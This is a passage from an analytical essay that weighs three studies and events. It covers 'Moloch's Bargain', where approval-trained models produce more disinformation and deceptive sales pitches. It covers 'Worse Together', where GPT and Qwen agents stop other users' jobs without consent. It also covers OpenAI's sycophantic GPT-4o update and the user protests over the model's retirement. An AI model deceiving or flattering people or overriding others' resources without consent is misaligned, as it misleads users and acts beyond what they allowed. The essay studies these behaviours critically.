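El and Zou's own summary is more dramatic. They report that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen with text feedback, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Their other headline comparisons combine results from different models or training methods. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric. For sales, they pair a 6.3 percent gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback.

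The 14 percent rise is the weakest number in the paper. El and Zou had GPT-4o check Llama's pitches three times. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54 percent of the pitches before training and the same share after. The whole rise comes from the other run, in which it flagged 1.76 percent before and 2.73 percent after. A commenter on the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* had some reason to mock the paper's "spurious precision".

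The models also didn't need to lie to win. Text feedback raised Llama's share of misleading sales pitches by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. Qwen's extra invented figures could account for at most about 3.1 points of its 7.5-point gain on social media. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, a company could filter out such messages and keep most of its advantage. In this experiment, honesty was only a very small competitive disadvantage, which is evidence against the version of Bostrom's third premise that Hendrycks relied on.

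Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama won more often on social media while producing fewer invented figures. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, where its pitches won 50.1 percent of the time, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each member lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more often, but problem behaviour rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour, compared with 18 with the original characters. Misrepresentation and populist language increased for every combination of model and training method, whereas encouragement of harmful acts fell in three of the four. Populist language is also a debatable sign of misalignment, since the check looked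 for phrases such as "take back" that many human speechwriters use on purpose.

The simulated audience was a good guide to what persuades people. El and Zou paid participants to choose between pairs of descriptions for 49 products, and they preferred the trained model's description in 56.2 percent of 925 choices, almost exactly as in the simulation. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and could not use the product, return it or warn other customers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

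The Qwen and Llama models used here are small and far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Their training rewarded only the audience's approval, while companies usually reward accuracy and safety as well. Some companies also restrict what customers may train. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service accepted the sales and social media material but rejected the election material. But anyone can train an open-weight model without a company's permission.

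*Moloch's Bargain* studies optimisation within one model. During training, the same model wrote both of the competing messages, and no rival seller gained customers by lying or imitated one who had. The experiment therefore doesn't show a multipolar trap, in which every seller lies and all end up worse off. It supports the narrower but still worrying conclusion that a developer who rewards a model only for approval can accidentally make it less truthful, even while instructing it to be truthful.

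### One agent each, or one for everybody

Nobody trained or selected the agents in the next experiment. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when agents act for different people who need the same resource. They compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In some teams the agents could send one another messages, and in others they couldn't. The researchers used 77 scenarios in four settings:

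- **Research budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight allowance for running AI jobs. In one scenario, four people's jobs need 288 million tokens and the allowance is 100 million.
- **Software release.** Four programmers each want a fix included before a deadline, but the machines that test the code can't get through all of them in time.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so an agent has to move a routine patient and find that person another time.
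- **Personal assistants.** A group places a shared food order or books a trip, and one member has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

For two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, teams that could exchange messages compared with the coordinator as follows:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
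| Research budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of included fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did. Teams without messages did worst with the research budget, where they achieved 7 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them.

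Few of these failures look like selfishness. When the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message arrived after that agent had ordered.

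GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did this less than once per run and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because someone was deciding which jobs to drop. In a multipolar trap, the interference would have lowered the total. Here it tended to accompany a higher total, though not necessarily a better outcome for the researchers whose jobs were stopped.

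The remedies also suggest that the problem was missing coordination more than conflicting interests. In the software setting, when Paliskara and colleagues told each Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, the agents reached about 97 percent of the best possible value, more than the coordinator did. Sharing the order would not be enough in a real trap, because the programmer at the bottom of the list would still gain by jumping the queue. With the research budget, adding an agent told to rank jobs by value raised teams of 4 and 8 above the coordinator, even when that agent could only give advice, but it did not do so for teams of 16. In the clinic, three plain instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent. The researchers tested these instructions only on teams, so the coordinator might also have improved with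 them.

A lead agent made almost no difference to the group orders. A software rule that prevented an agent from checking out until it had read its messages did help. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, 73 percent of Opus 5 teams honoured the request with this rule and 46 percent did so without it. The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied likewise did well without a central authority, using rules fitted to their own resource.

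*Worse Together* is therefore evidence of a coordination failure. It doesn't test whether selection favours selfish agents, since the agents stayed the same and none was copied more for doing well. It may also overstate how well a coordinator would do, because its coordinator saw everybody's requests in full, and people with opposed interests might not trust one agent with that information. The software setting has only three scenarios. Claude models judged whether agents had obtained consent, and their judgements weren't checked against human ones, although the main scores came directly from the logs. However, Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have no leader and no common rules.

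### GPT-4o: a flattering model and its defenders

OpenAI selected among variants of a model in April 2025. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow these to a handful, which it tried out on some of its users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

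Training had made the model more flattering before the trial with users favoured a flattering version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

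Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI released HH on 25 April because the users who had tried it liked it. Other users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model answered that it had potential. On 28 April, OpenAI began withdrawing the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It then added tests for sycophancy and said that such problems could now block a release.

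So far, the episode fits Boudry and Friederich's domestication view well. Like a breeder, OpenAI noticed an unwanted trait, withdrew the model that had it and began to test for the trait. But OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The flattery survived because it came in the same model as traits that OpenAI wanted.

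The most obviously flattering model lasted three days, but a subtler one remained the standard model for more than three months, until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Corner-cutting AIs can likewise remain in use when tests miss them. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These reports don't establish how much of the harm the flattery caused, but they explain why OpenAI wanted a model that agreed with people less.

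*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* had predicted much of this in 2023. Hendrycks expected training on human approval to reward flattery. He also warned that people who relied on AIs emotionally would resist switching them off, even if the AIs were becoming dangerous in other ways, and he expected charming and funny AIs to be especially good at winning attachment.

In August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users, people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. A student told the company that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described a need for it at work. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*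 (2026) cites a researcher who called this attachment a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

The protest supports Hendrycks's prediction, but it was smaller and more mixed than it may have seemed. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, and many objected to losing a choice they had paid for. In a much larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 15 percent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and another 15 percent were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People might have protested in much the same way over ordinary software they liked. Users had also laughed at HH, so they were defending a warm model rather than the most flattering one.

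Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates its appeal, since most users had no access to the model, but the company evidently felt able to disappoint those who still used it. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use the model in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and software developers could still access it after that.

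GPT-4o's warmth carried over to later models after it was retired. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. In Hendrycks's broad sense, GPT-4o had passed on some of its information. But a friendly manner isn't the same as flattery. Boudry could fairly compare that manner to a spaniel's ears, which people breed for because they like them.

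But in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI chose which versions to copy throughout, as the domestication view requires, but its rivals influenced those choices, as Hendrycks had said they would.
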